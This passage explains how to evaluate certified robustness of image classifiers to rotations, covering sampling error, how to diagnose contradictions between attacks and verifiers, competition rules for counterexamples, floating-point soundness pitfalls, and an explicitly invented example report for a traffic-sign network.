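With 100 images, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for a certified accuracy of 86% and 4.8 points for 65%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 78% to 92% for the first and 55% to 74% for the second. With 1,000 images, the standard errors would be 1.1 and 1.5 points.

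Yang and colleagues measured 49% on the small test set and 42.3% on the full one. The difference of 6.7 points is about 1.4 standard errors for 100 images, so it can easily arise by chance.

A narrow gap between the two accuracies is also uncertain. One of the 100 CIFAR-10 images is undecided, but the undecided share of the full test set could be as high as about 5%. On MNIST, every correctly classified digit in the sample has a certificate, yet up to 3% of all test images could be correctly classified but impossible to certify with the same settings.

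### When an attack breaks a certified image

If the attack breaks an image that has a certificate, something is wrong, and the tester should find the cause before publishing either number. Replaying the failure narrows it down:

1. Check that the saved parameters lie within the range.
2. Apply them to the original image with the verifier's own transformation code.
3. Run the exact network that the verifier analysed, and record the margin between the true label and its strongest rival.

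If the failure disappears in the second step, the attack and the verifier transform images differently. If it disappears in the third, they used different networks or processed the input differently. If it remains with a clear margin, the verifier probably has a bug. A guarantee can also fail because its theorem doesn't account for interpolation, as with the uncorrected rotation radii that Fischer and colleagues tested.

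*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual competition for neural network verifiers handles such conflicts. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a failure must supply a valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it themselves with fixed software.

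Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs slightly exceeded the allowed limits. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because a property may hold within the limits and fail just outside them. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the condition for a failure by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't invalidate another tool's proof. A geometric test could use the same rule. A failure at 30.001° would not count against a certificate for ±30°, and a near tie at 29° would need further checking.

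Near ties arise because computers round intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds, and the order of its operations can depend on the hardware and software. An attacker could build a network that gives wrong labels only in one environment. The tester should therefore also replay failures on the system that will run the network.

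Published totals reveal a contradiction only if the certified accuracy is higher than the attacked accuracy. For the standard MNIST network, 52 images were broken and 12 were certified, so all 12 could be among the broken ones and the totals would still look normal. Publishing the outcome for every image makes such errors visible if the verifier also ran on the broken images.

Finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound, since an attack can miss the same failures as the verifier. *SoundnessBench* (2024) offers a stronger test. It uses networks trained to fail on 206 chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks, so a correct verifier cannot prove those cases robust. The 2025 competition included problems based on this idea, and its report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), notes that any claimed proof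 on them probably indicates a bug. For geometric robustness, a tester could train a small network to fail on an image only when it is rotated by about 17°, then check that the verifier does not certify it.

### A model report

The following report describes an invented evaluation of a traffic-sign classifier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional network, 43 classes, 32 × 32 colour images, single precision, no random steps; exact file published |
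| Test images | 1,000 drawn at random from the test set; list published |
| Range | Rotations within ±10° about the centre, no shifts |
| Transformation | One bilinear interpolation from the original, black corners added before normalisation, no rounding to 8 bits |
| Attack | Unmodified image and 1,000 uniform random draws per image; any misclassification counts |
| Verifier | Super-DeepG with 1° splits, then 0.1° splits where needed; limit of 10 minutes per image |
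| Extra search | 2,001 evenly spaced angles for each image still undecided |
| Consistency check | Both programs ran on all correctly classified images. A first run broke 9 certified images because the attack filled the corners after normalisation. After a correction and a complete rerun, there were no contradictions. |

| Outcome | Images | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any transformation | 142 | 14.2% |
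| Broken by random draws | 57 | 5.7% |
| Broken only by the extra search | 4 | 0.4% |
| Certified with 1° splits | 738 | 73.8% |
| Certified only with 0.1° splits | 33 | 3.3% |
| Undecided, no proof found | 19 | 1.9% |
| Undecided, time limit reached | 7 | 0.7% |

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 85.8% |
| Attacked, 1 draw | 83.9% |
| Attacked, 10 draws | 82.0% |
| Attacked, 100 draws | 80.8% |
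| Attacked, 1,000 draws | 80.1% |
| Attacked, including the extra search | 79.7% |
| Certified | 77.1% |

On these 1,000 images, worst-case accuracy for rotations within ±10° is between 77.1% and 79.7%. For the population from which the test images come, it is between 74.5% and 82.2% with 95% confidence. The certificates assume exact arithmetic, and the evaluation doesn't cover shifts, perspective changes or larger rotations.
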